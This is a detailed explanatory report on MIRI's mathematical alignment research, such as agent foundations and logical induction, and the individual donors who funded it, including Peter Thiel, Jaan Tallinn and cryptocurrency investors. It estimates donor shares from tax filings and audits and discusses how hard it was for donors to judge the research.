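# Individual and community donors who funded MIRI's mathematical alignment research

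## What was MIRI's mathematical research, and why was it hard for a donor to check?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that spent much of the 2010s on mathematics it hoped would make future artificial intelligence safe. It worried that machines far more capable than people, which nobody at the time knew how to build, might pursue goals that harm us. Much of its money came from a few wealthy technologists, holders of cryptocurrency, and a larger number of supporters who answered its public appeals. These individual donors were funding theory, and their ability to judge it depended on what the theory was and how much an outsider could tell about its worth.

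### From building AI to proving theorems

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a compiled chronology, its stated purpose in tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was the institute's name for a superhuman AI whose goals are safe for people. From early on, then, the institute planned for safety as a feature of an AI it would build itself. Staff started a programming language for this work, called Flare, but dropped it in 2003.

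The institute then began to focus more on the dangers of AI. Sometime between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. By 2005, the year the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, its people were giving talks at Stanford University and elsewhere on AI as a threat to human existence. Its official purpose stayed the same through 2006.

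For some years the Singularity Institute mainly explained and publicised the problem. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose professional staff examined the organisation closely in 2016, the institute spent this period writing for the public, influencing intellectuals and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 the institute changed its name to MIRI and made technical research its main activity.

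| Date | What the organisation was doing |
|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | Designing a Friendly AI that it intends to build |
| 2005–2012 | Writing and speaking about the dangers of AI; the Singularity Summit runs yearly from 2006 |
| 2013 | Takes the name MIRI and turns to full-time technical research |
| December 2014 | Publishes its mathematical research agenda |
| May 2016 | Adds a second agenda, closer to present-day machine learning |
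| September 2016 | Publishes *Logical Induction* |
| 2018 | Stops publishing most new research by default |
| 2023–2024 | Changes its leadership and moves toward policy and governance |

Someone who gave in 2006 was paying for essays, talks and a conference. Someone who gave in 2016 was paying mostly for theorems.

### The problems of agent foundations

MIRI released its December 2014 agenda with six supporting papers, listed in its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). From 2016 MIRI called the programme "agent foundations". An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and the programme studied how an ideal agent should reason and decide.

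Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, justified beginning with ideals by arguing that testing a very capable system would never be enough. They cited an experiment in which a search program, set to evolve an oscillator circuit, turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The program could not have found that solution in a simulation with only the parts that seemed relevant. A smarter system would find stranger solutions, so its designers would need to understand beforehand why it should behave well.

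One group of problems concerned how an agent should make decisions when others can predict it or run a copy of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a deterministic program playing this game against an exact copy of itself, which must make the same move. An agent that reasons in the ordinary causal way treats its opponent's move as fixed, because neither player can physically affect the other, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and both do worse than if they had cooperated. It is easy to say in words that the agent should have cooperated, but nobody had a satisfactory formula for reaching that answer. A formula has to settle what would happen if a program did something that it never in fact does. It also has to settle what counts as a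 copy, including whether the same algorithm in another programming language counts, or a program that makes the same move 98% of the time.

Another problem was logical uncertainty. A person may not know where a ball will come out of a box because they don't know what machinery is inside. They may also know exactly what the machinery is and still not know where the ball will come out, because tracing its path would take too long. Standard probability theory can represent the first kind of uncertainty but not the second, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of a hypothesis, which is almost never true in practice.

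Another problem was how an AI that improves itself or builds a better AI could decide whether to trust its successor. It cannot work out in advance everything the successor would do, because then the successor would be no smarter than its maker. It has to argue in general terms, and the natural argument is that the successor reasons much as it does, and its own reasoning is sound, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. Results in mathematical logic from the 1930s block this step. A sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, and an agent that reasons by formal proof and vouches for its own soundness anyway falls into contradiction. MIRI called the general problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict something smarter than oneself.

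### An example: logical induction

MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its earlier results, so it is a fair example by which to judge the research. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses the problem of logical uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. By the laws of probability, a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2, since the digit's value follows logically from that statement. A reasoner who has not done the calculation should presumably assign it a probability nearer 10%. The researchers wanted a way to assign such probabilities to every statement in a formal mathematical language and improve them over time.

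They use a market to model reasoning. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true, so a reasoner with a belief of 50% will buy or sell at 50 cents. Each day, a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proven statements, and many traders receive the prices and place orders. Each trader is a computer program whose running time may grow only polynomially with the day number, the usual mathematical proxy for feasible computation.

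Traders can profit from foolish prices. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and collect a dollar whichever is true, without knowing what the statement is about. The exact definition of exploitation uses the value of a trader's cash and shares on each day, calculated under every assignment of true and false that the theorems proved by then allow. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and all such assignments, stay above some fixed floor but have no ceiling, so that it risks a limited loss for an unlimited possible gain. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no feasible trader exploits its prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) later gave a rough version of this criterion in a single sentence.

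The main theorem is that logical inductors exist and that a computer could in principle run one. The proof gives an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm pools the orders of a growing list of traders, giving each a budget and assigning smaller weights to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing.

Such prices might not exist. For example, a statement might assert that its own price is below 50 cents. If traders may buy it whenever it costs less than 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price clears the market. The paper therefore requires a trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

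The reasoner's beliefs must be sensible because a trader could exploit silly ones. Suppose a price swung forever between less than 40 cents and more than 60. A trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never holding more than one share. The construction rules out such exploitation, so the price must settle. By similar arguments, the settled prices obey the laws of probability, and the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n if the digits are as hard to predict as they seem. If a feasible program can write out an endless series of provable statements, their prices approach $1, often well before the proofs are found. The reasoner also learns to trust its later beliefs over its present ones, which is relevant to the problem of successors.

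That is a lot to get from one condition. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted in such a reasoner, and their algorithm has 12 of them, though some only in the limit.

"Logical Induction" says that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and calls the running time "abysmal". It also proves that there is no general way to compute how long the good behaviour will take to appear. No computable function can take any statement and return a day by which, if the statement is provable, its price will be close to $1 from then on. Such a function would let a computer decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. There is also no obvious way to point the algorithm at one question of interest. It remained unclear how well the algorithm would handle suppositions that are logically impossible, which is the difficulty with the copy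 in the prisoner's dilemma.

The theorems don't show that any real AI system becomes safer. Garrabrant and colleagues believed that designers would find it easier to build reliable systems if they could relate their rough working methods to an ideal that behaves well. They had a precedent in Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Nobody can compute its predictions, but its basic method of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. The hope is reasonable, but the theorems aren't evidence for it, because they would be true even if no AI designer ever found a use for them.

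### What a donor could find out

A donor might have asked whether MIRI's proofs were valid, whether the problems it studied mattered, or whether solving them would lower the risk from AI. People use "checkable" for all three, which causes confusion. In this report, a checkable result is one that would let an outsider tell whether the research was making AI safer, so a valid proof alone does not qualify.

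Anyone with the training and patience could check whether MIRI's proofs were valid by reading them, but few people had both. *Logical Induction* runs to well over a hundred pages. In 2016, Open Philanthropy commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's recent results, and for one of the papers it had trouble finding even one reviewer with the right background. Logical induction got no outside review in that round because MIRI had not yet written it up. The reviewers mostly found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. These criticisms concern significance and pace, and none in Open Philanthropy's published account concerns a faulty proof.

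Donors could find only conflicting opinions on whether the problems mattered. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, wrote that they "must be solved" before anyone could build smarter-than-human systems reliably aligned with human interests. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers generally did not think that solving them would be crucial, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if AI powerful enough to transform society came within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. A donor in 2016 could not yet know whether that would happen. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that he might understand the problem better. But people may also stay with a subject for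 years because they already think it worthwhile.

MIRI's way of choosing problems made outside judgement even harder. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately chose "uncrowded" topics that few others were studying and that ordinary AI research might never reach. That is a sensible rule for anyone hoping to add something new, but it leaves hardly anyone qualified to assess the work. Before the 2016 review, MIRI predicted that without far more discussion than the reviewers had time for, they would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, a donor could learn very little from a bad review.

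Even by MIRI's own account, no one could yet tell whether solving the problems would lower the risk. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know precisely what problem a safe system should solve and precisely why a given working system could be expected to solve it. They wrote that the second question could not be answered until practical smarter-than-human systems existed.

Soares and Fallenstein defended an early start with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, a search through the tree of possible moves. No computer could carry it out in full, but it supplied the conceptual tools of computer chess. The analogy shows that impractical theory can matter, but it is much less help in predicting which theory will, because we know Shannon's ideas were right from the chess programs that came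 later. MIRI's donors had nothing comparable to look at, and Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many cases application had come before theory.

Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety, in addition to the reviews and a day-long meeting with the advisers. The organisation remained unconvinced of the research's value and called its view of the agenda's potential particularly tentative. It made a modest grant anyway, partly in case it was wrong. A year later, a machine learning researcher whom its advisers rated highly wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) cites that review as a significant reason to give more. The review increased Open Philanthropy's confidence that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving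 extremely valuable, though the funder remained sceptical on the balance of its advisers' arguments. Someone giving a few hundred dollars could not commission reviews from eight academics, and had to rely on MIRI's arguments or on trust in the people making them.

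## How much of the money came from individuals?

Between 2010 and 2025, MIRI received about $63.9 million in gifts and grants, and individuals gave roughly 70% of it. The figure is 68% or 73%, depending on how one counts two grantmakers that have passed on money from Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype. MIRI doesn't publish this percentage, so any estimate has to come from donor lists, tax filings and audits, which don't match perfectly.

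A gift counts as individual here if the person who owned the money decided to give it. Gifts from private foundations that serve one person or family, such as Peter Thiel's, also count as individual. Open Philanthropy's grants count as institutional because its staff choose them, even though most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a $10 million gift from Moskovitz himself, which counts as individual although it presumably came from the same fortune.

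### The largest donors

The best single source is MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, dated 30 April 2026, which gives lifetime totals for donors who have given at least $5,000 and wish to be recognised. The table below uses those totals and adds large gifts that MIRI announced elsewhere.

| Donor | Lifetime total | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | Staffed grantmaker |
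| Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15,592,829 in 2021, plus one earlier gift | Individual |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million, in 2026 | Individual |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | Inventor and co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $3,372,000 | Grantmaker, passes on money from Tallinn |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million, in 2026 | Individual |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | Developer of Skype and Kazaa |
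| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | Private foundation of Peter Thiel |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $1,101,000 | Grantmaker, passes on money from Tallinn |
| Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $1.01 million, in 2017 | Individual, possibly the 2021 donor |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $788,994 | Grantmaking fund run by EA Funds |
| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 | Developer of the Ripple and Stellar payment systems |
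| Loren Merritt | $750,000 | Developer of the x264 video software |
| Edwin Evans | $639,196 | Co-founder of the company Linc Global |
| Richard Schwall | $573,730 | Founder of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens |
| Blake Borgeson | $510,492 | MIRI board member |

About 175 of the entries on the list are people, couples or family foundations, and together they gave $17.9 million. Eight of them gave $11.9 million of that. The unnamed investor of 2021 gave nearly as much in one gift as all 175 together gave over the organisation's whole history. MIRI counts 4,872 contributors, and about 4,700 of them are not on the list, presumably mostly because they gave less than $5,000.

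Some donors were also insiders. Evans and Borgeson sit on MIRI's board without pay, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of the organisation's tax filings. Scott Worley and Nicolas Tarleton, who gave about $50,000 and $20,000, are listed as employees in the same filings. They could all judge the research from much closer than an ordinary donor.

The list is an imperfect record of who paid because MIRI includes in each donor's total any "matching funds leveraged", meaning money that a larger donor added because of the gift. If someone gives $1,000 and a matcher adds another $1,000, the first donor's total rises by $2,000. The matcher's own total may also rise by $1,000, so adding up the list can count the same money twice. MIRI doesn't separate the matching money from the rest, so the totals in the table could overstate what some people paid.

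The list also leaves out people who didn't ask for recognition. It doesn't include Robert F. Zahra Jr, who gave the Singularity Institute $123,000 in 2007, according to *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's examination of the institute's tax filings. MIRI's separate *Transparency and Financials* page is meant to name everyone who has given at least $500,000. It mentions the anonymous investors but omits Moskovitz and SFF, which has given more than six times that amount.

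### The anonymous donors of 2017 and 2021

MIRI has given conflicting accounts of its largest individual donor. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, MIRI's 2021 announcement of the record gift, describes the donor as a cryptocurrency investor who had given $1.01 million in 2017. But MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page dates the record donor's gifts to 2018 and 2021, and attributes the 2017 gift to "a different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor". A November 2024 copy of the page has the same wording.

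If the announcement is right, the record donor has given at least $16.6 million. If the transparency page is right, that person has given $15.6 million plus an undisclosed amount in 2018, and someone else gave the $1.01 million.

The order of names on MIRI's transparency page is a weak clue to how much individual donors gave. MIRI seems to rank donors by size, and both versions of the page list the 2017 donor between the Thiel Foundation, with $1,627,000, and BERI, with $1,101,000. If that donor had given only $1.01 million, they should be listed below BERI. They may have made other gifts, or MIRI may have added matching money to their total. The page also lists the record donor above Open Philanthropy, which would require at least $332,000 beyond the 2021 gift. A gift in either 2017 or 2018 could account for the difference.

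The word "different" looks deliberate, and MIRI kept it when it revised the page, so an error in the 2021 post seems somewhat more likely. But neither page explains the discrepancy. It affects how concentrated the giving was but not the individual share, since the money came from individuals whether there was one donor or two.

### Income by year

ProPublica has figures for 2010 to 2024 from Form 990, American nonprofits' annual tax return. The 2025 figures in the table come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*. The last column covers both personal gifts and institutional grants.

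| Year | Total revenue | Gifts and grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.91M | $0.76M |
| 2011 | $0.95M | $0.66M |
| 2012 | $1.63M | $1.01M |
| 2013 | $1.72M | $1.33M |
| 2014 | $1.13M | $1.24M |
| 2015 | $1.66M | $1.58M |
| 2016 | $2.36M | $2.28M |
| 2017 | $5.94M | $5.85M |
| 2018 | $5.71M | $5.52M |
| 2019 | $4.76M | $4.55M |
| 2020 | $7.84M | $7.63M |
| 2021 | $25.56M | $25.77M |
| 2022 | $1.91M | $1.60M |
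| 2023 | $1.86M | $1.20M |
| 2024 | $1.53M | $0.60M |
| 2025 (audited) | $4.58M | $2.29M |

Total revenue is a poor guide to how much donors gave because it includes investment results. In 2014 and 2021 it was lower than gifts and grants because MIRI lost money on assets it sold. Audited revenue also includes changes in the value of investments that MIRI still holds. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) puts revenue for 2022 at minus $490,936, whereas that year's tax return shows $1.91 million. The two documents agree to the dollar on gifts and grants, so the estimates below use gifts and grants instead of total revenue.

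Two gifts in 2021, the record donation and one from Buterin, totaled $20.0 million. That was more than three-quarters of that year's gifts and grants, and almost a third of everything MIRI received from donors in these 16 years.

### The individual share in three periods

The most reliable method is to take the total of all gifts and grants and subtract what institutions gave. This includes the thousands of small donors and the anonymous ones, whom adding up named individuals would miss. It also avoids most of the double counting of matched money. But the lists give lifetime totals without dates, so someone has to decide which period each institution's money belongs to.

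| Period | Gifts and grants | Individual share if SFF and BERI are institutional | Individual share if SFF and BERI are individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 (figures for 2010–2012) | $2.43M | nearly all | nearly all |
| 2013–2019 | $22.34M | 58% | 63% |
| 2020–2025 | $39.09M | 72% | 77% |
| 2010–2025 | $63.85M | 68% | 73% |

Before 2013, none of the large institutional funders had begun to give, and the organisation was much smaller. In February 2011 the institute told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that it was spending around $500,000 a year. *SIAI* had expected to find a broad base of small donations and admitted to having been badly wrong. Thiel, Zahra and the investor Brian Cartmell gave $323,000 in 2007, most of the public support that year. Income from donors had begun to grow in 2006 because new large donors arrived.

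The "nearly all" in the table refers to donated money. The institute also received $736,000 in program fees from the Singularity Summit between 2010 and 2012. The table counts the Thiel Foundation as an individual donor, which seems right because one man funded it. The foundation's lifetime total equals about two-thirds of all gifts from 2010 to 2012, so counting every foundation as institutional would give a very different answer for the early years.

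Open Philanthropy was the main institutional donor from 2013 to 2019. An older copy of MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, dated 13 November 2021, gives Open Philanthropy's total as $14.76 million. About $7.7 million of that was a 2020 grant, which leaves about $7.06 million for earlier years. By the date of that list, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Future of Life Institute, the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving, and the trading firm Alameda Research had given a combined $1.25 million, and BERI had given $1.1 million.

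The calculation assumes that all of these smaller grants arrived before 2020. On that assumption, institutions supplied $9.4 million of the $22.3 million, and individuals supplied the rest, or 58%. Counting BERI's money as individual raises that share to 63%. Some of the smaller grants probably arrived in 2020 or 2021. If all of them did, the individual share for 2013–2019 would be 68%, and the lower figure for 2020–2025 would fall from 72% to 66%.

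MIRI recorded only $7.63 million from all donors in 2020, less than the grant it received from Open Philanthropy that year, so part of the grant must appear in a later year's accounts. Instalments of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants may likewise have been recorded after the end of 2019.

From 2020 to 2025, Open Philanthropy gave about $8.9 million, which includes the 2020 grant and $1.17 million that MIRI added to Open Philanthropy's total between its 2021 and 2026 lists. The smaller institutions gave $0.3 million. SFF's giving is harder to date. MIRI's November 2021 list had no entry for it, but an article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, put its giving at nearly $900,000 by July 2022. The 2026 list shows $3.37 million from SFF.

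SFF's latest total appears to include $1.6 million that it promised as a match for MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser. Most of that match can't be in the 2025 accounts, because individuals gave $1.80 million in the fundraiser and MIRI's audited gifts and grants for the whole year came to only $2.29 million. The calculation therefore counts $1.77 million of SFF money before 2026. If SFF's total doesn't include the match, the lower figure for the period is 68% instead of 72%.

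### Is SFF and BERI money really Tallinn's?

Tallinn gave MIRI $1.63 million in his own name. He also supplied money that reached it through SFF and BERI, but MIRI's lists and audits don't break down either organisation's total by original donor. His full contribution is therefore somewhere between $1.63 million and $6.1 million, which is the total if all the SFF and BERI money were his. At $6.1 million, he would rank above Buterin.

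Even the division between gifts credited to Tallinn and gifts credited to SFF may have changed. His personal total rose by exactly $546,000 between the 2021 and 2026 lists, when SFF first appeared as a separate entry. A donor can give directly on a fund's advice, and a charity might reasonably record such a gift under either name.

Both classifications are defensible. Counting Tallinn's money as his own, whatever route it took, shows whose wealth paid for the research. Classifying it by who chose the grants shows who judged the research, and an organisation that selects among applicants does at least part of the work that Open Philanthropy's staff do. For this report's question of why people paid for theory they could rarely check, who judged the research seems more important. That favours the lower figures, though the choice changes the overall share by less than five percentage points.

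Whether SFF counts as an individual or institutional donor matters more if the two very large gifts of 2021 are excluded. On the same assumptions, individuals gave 43% of the remaining money in 2020–2025 if SFF is institutional and 52% if it is individual. Individuals provided most of MIRI's money in these years under both classifications only because of those two gifts, which came from two cryptocurrency holders.

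The audits offer a partial check because they separate "grants and contracts" from "contributions". From 2022 to 2024, contributions were $1.11 million of $3.40 million (33%), according to the 2023 report and MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025). Their share rose to 64% in 2025.

These labels only roughly separate individuals from institutions. The audited contributions for 2025 were $1.47 million, less than the $1.80 million that MIRI says individuals gave in its December appeal alone. Some of that money arrived in early 2026. Some came through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants, and the auditors may have classed those gifts as grants.

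Earlier gifts from individuals kept paying for MIRI's work even when individuals gave a low share of its new income. MIRI spent $18.7 million from 2022 to 2024, more than five times what it received in gifts and grants, and covered most of the difference from its reserves. Those reserves had grown by $20.1 million in 2021, almost exactly the value of the two large cryptocurrency gifts. The record donor had limited how much MIRI could spend each year, so some of the money from 2021 was still paying for work in 2025.

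## What did Peter Thiel think he was paying for?

The Singularity Institute's first backers were two of its founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a reposted encyclopedia article, calls them internet entrepreneurs. The institute did not accept donations until April 2001, after it had obtained tax-exempt status, so the founders presumably funded its first eight months. It is unclear how much they gave. MIRI's page listing donors of at least $500,000 does not name the Atkinses, but it also leaves out some larger donors.

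The other early contributors were mostly futurists and transhumanists, people who hope technology will help humans overcome their biological limits. They and the Atkinses were paying for the institute's original plan to build an AI itself, at a time when nobody was yet offering them a programme of mathematical research.

Peter Thiel became the institute's first large outside donor five years later. He had co-founded the payments company PayPal, made the first outside investment in Facebook and started a hedge fund. By his own account at the time, he was backing clever people who worked on an important problem that neither companies nor governments would pay for. He said little about what work they would do, and there is no record of him mentioning theorems.

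### The gifts

Thiel's first known gift was an offer to match other people's donations dollar for dollar. The offer ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 and reached its $100,000 limit, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He joined the institute's board of advisers six days before the offer ended. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, an announcement of the first Singularity Summit that May, lists him as a speaker.

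In May 2007 the institute opened a larger appeal with $400,000 in matching money. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* reproduces part of the announcement, including a statement evidently by Thiel. He pledged $200,000 and offered another $50,000 if donors met half of the challenge within 45 days.

He seems not to have paid the full pledge that year. *SIAI* found that the three largest donors of 2007 gave $323,000 in total, and subtracting Zahra's gift leaves $200,000 for Thiel and Cartmell together. Thiel may have paid more in 2008, or other donors may not have given enough for him to owe the full amount.

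In an interview in February 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, asked Jasen Murray and others at the institute about its finances. They told him that it had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. If those figures are right, Thiel supplied between 36% and 50% of its income.

These were rough estimates. The institute later complained that Murray, who ran its fellows programme, had represented it badly. Karnofsky replied that the institute's president, Michael Vassar, had arranged the meeting, and that its chief operating officer, Amy Willey, had commented on the notes before publication. Willey gave the 2009 gross receipts as exactly $631,794 and expected the 2010 total to be higher. The 2010 tax return bears her out, showing $760,000 in gifts and grants, which would make Thiel's share about a third. The dispute over Murray's standing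 matters more for his account of the institute's plans than for this number, which is at least plausible.

In December 2010 Thiel brought some 200 wealthy acquaintances to an auditorium in San Francisco for an event he called "Breakthrough Philanthropy". Eight organisations, including the Singularity Institute, presented for about five minutes each. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*, the Thiel Foundation would match each guest's gifts until New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organisation. The institute could therefore have received at most about $200,000 from Thiel this way, if every guest gave it $1,000.

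| Date | Thiel's gift or offer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 – February 2006 | Matching offer, fully used | $100,000 |
| 2007 | Matching pledge | $200,000, with $50,000 more on a condition; under $200,000 paid that year |
| Year before February 2011 | Gifts, by the institute's estimate | About $250,000 |
| December 2010 | Matching offer to guests | At most about $200,000, perhaps already in the line above |
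| Undated | Rest of the foundation's lifetime total | Roughly $1.1 million |

The last row is the foundation's $1,627,000 minus the dated gifts, which total about $550,000 if the $250,000 includes the December 2010 money. The remainder would be larger if Thiel made some of the early gifts personally rather than through the foundation, which he set up only in 2006.

The date of Thiel's last gift is uncertain because MIRI lists the foundation's total giving but not the years. It was probably after the 2011 interview. If he gave the missing $1.1 million in 2008 and 2009 alone, he supplied nearly all of the institute's income in both years, assuming its 2008 income was similar to 2009's. Steadier giving seems more likely. The missing money would cover gifts of $250,000 in each of 2008, 2009, 2011 and 2012, with a little left over. This is a guess, and he could equally have given less each year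 for longer.

### What the institute said it would do with the money

In its 2007 appeal, the institute told donors that humanity would probably create a powerful artificial intelligence in the coming decades, and that its purpose was to confront "the opportunity and the risk". The money would expand its research, education and outreach. A notice sent to the popular technology blog Boing Boing, *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"*, was a little more specific, describing a long-term research programme to develop safe, stable systems that improve themselves.

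This was close to the institute's official purpose, which it had changed that same month to developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of tasks people can. A donor could fairly have read either text as a promise to build such an AI. In September 2007 the institute made Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build one, its director of research. The following year it helped him found OpenCog, a project to build a general AI. Eleven interns worked on it in the first summer.

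By early 2011 the money was paying for a mixture of projects, including some theory. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books. Vassar was planning a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects such as diet and nutrition. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals. One of the main theoretical questions was how to build something that can keep rewriting its own source code while keeping the same overall goal, an early form of the problem of trusting one's successors. The fellows, short-term visitors who lived at the institute's expense, were also trying to formalise updateless decision theory.

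The salaries in Karnofsky's notes allow a rough estimate of how much the theory cost. The institute spent about $500,000 a year, including $226,000 on its four full-time employees and around $180,000 on the fellows programme. The full-time employees mostly had other jobs, so the fellows, and researchers paid from the same budget, did most of the theory. If Thiel's $250,000 was spread across the institute's activities in proportion to its spending, about $90,000 went to the fellows programme. Even this probably overstates his spending on theory, since the fellows also studied why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

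### His reasons, in 2007

Ronald Bailey interviewed Thiel for Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* between sessions of the second Singularity Summit in September 2007, which Thiel had launched with a party at his San Francisco home. Asked why he supported the institute, Thiel called it "a group of really smart people working on an important problem" and then gave his general rule for philanthropy.

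Thiel wanted to give to worthwhile causes that markets would not fund. Some work benefits everyone a little, so nobody has enough reason to pay for it alone. He looked for projects with horizons of 20, 30 or 40 years, too long for a company to profit from. Governments and universities might also pass them over because they were too unconventional or fitted nobody's political programme. He thought such areas were "probably systematically underfunded" and that the institute was a great example.

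This is a respectable argument, and most of it concerns the absence of other funders. It explains why a good project of this kind might be short of money, but a bad one would be too. To tell them apart, a donor needs to judge the work itself, and the only judgement Thiel offered was that the people were really smart.

Thiel was also giving up the test he relied on as an investor, who learns within a few years whether customers want the product. His rule selected causes that had no customers and horizons so long that he might be old before anyone knew whether the work had succeeded. Karnofsky, considering the same institute, asked for substitutes for that test, such as patents, publications, commercially viable inventions, or anything else that many people had tried to do and few had managed. He accepted much of the institute's case about AI but declined to endorse the institute because he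 could not tell whether it had the right team.

The institute answered Karnofsky partly by citing its donors. When asked who took the institute seriously, its representatives said its two biggest endorsers were probably Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, the other important early backer. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel's support and was not persuaded by it. It may well have persuaded others, but a donor who gave because Thiel did was relying on a judgement about the team that Thiel never explained in detail.

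Bailey also asked whether Thiel was betting that the Singularity would happen. Thiel wouldn't put a probability on it. He conceded that there was something "kind of unscientific" about the idea, since nobody can run an experiment on a one-time event, but he thought it too strict to demand that the idea be falsifiable. He said that nobody in the early twentieth century could have calculated the odds of a communist revolution, but people would still have done well to worry about one.

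By the 2010 event, Thiel had an answer for people who found such causes strange. He separated "extensive" technologies, which copy what already works, from "intensive" ones, which make the best things in the world dramatically better. He told his guests that any truly new intensive technology would look weird. That's true, but many wrong ideas look weird too, and a donor who expects good ideas to look weird has little reason to listen when outsiders object.

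### One cause among several

The institute was never Thiel's largest charitable interest. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million in matching money to the Methuselah Foundation for anti-ageing research, more than twice what his own foundation ever gave the institute. Inside Philanthropy's *Thiel Foundation* reports that he also gave over $1 million to the Seasteading Institute, which he co-founded in 2008 to establish floating cities outside the control of existing governments.

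Supporters of the two causes overlapped. Fight Aging!, a site that campaigns for longer healthy lives, wrote in 2007 that the Singularity Institute and the Methuselah Foundation shared major donors, volunteers and old friendships, and raised money in much the same places. Thiel discussed both causes in a single answer to Bailey, calling life extension "similarly underfunded". The Thiel Foundation's *Got an idea that will change the world* (2010), a flyer for its $100,000 grants to teenagers, lists the institute alongside Facebook and PayPal as a source of mentors. Thiel apparently saw the institute as part of his network as well as a research project.

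His foundation could easily afford the gifts. The Thiel Foundation distributed $5.2 million in 2010, according to its *Form 990-PF* (2015), so the institute's $250,000 was about 5% of a year's spending. That sum was a third of the gifts the institute received in a year.

Parloff (2014), in *Peter Thiel disagrees with you*, reported that Thiel also liked to pick issues where a gift would do some good in itself and draw attention to something broader. The Singularity Institute of 2007 suited this very well, with its summit, its essays and a subject that hardly anyone else discussed. A proof about self-reference draws much less attention. Parloff's long profile covers anti-ageing research, seasteading, the grants to teenagers and a programme for science startups, but does not mention the institute.

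### What he remembered in 2023

Thiel described this differently in a talk at the Oxford Union in January 2023, transcribed in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). He recalled that around 2003, people in this circle thought very intelligent computers would be somewhat dangerous and that making them friendly would take hard work, but they were broadly hopeful. The Singularity Institute, he said, had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", in which progress would be faster but pursued with a little care.

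When Thiel met many of the same people again by 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI forward. To him, the group had turned into something like an "escapist Burning Man camp" and had moved from transhumanism to something "Luddite". He found this confirmed in an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky declared that humanity was not going to solve AI alignment and should aim to die with slightly more dignity.

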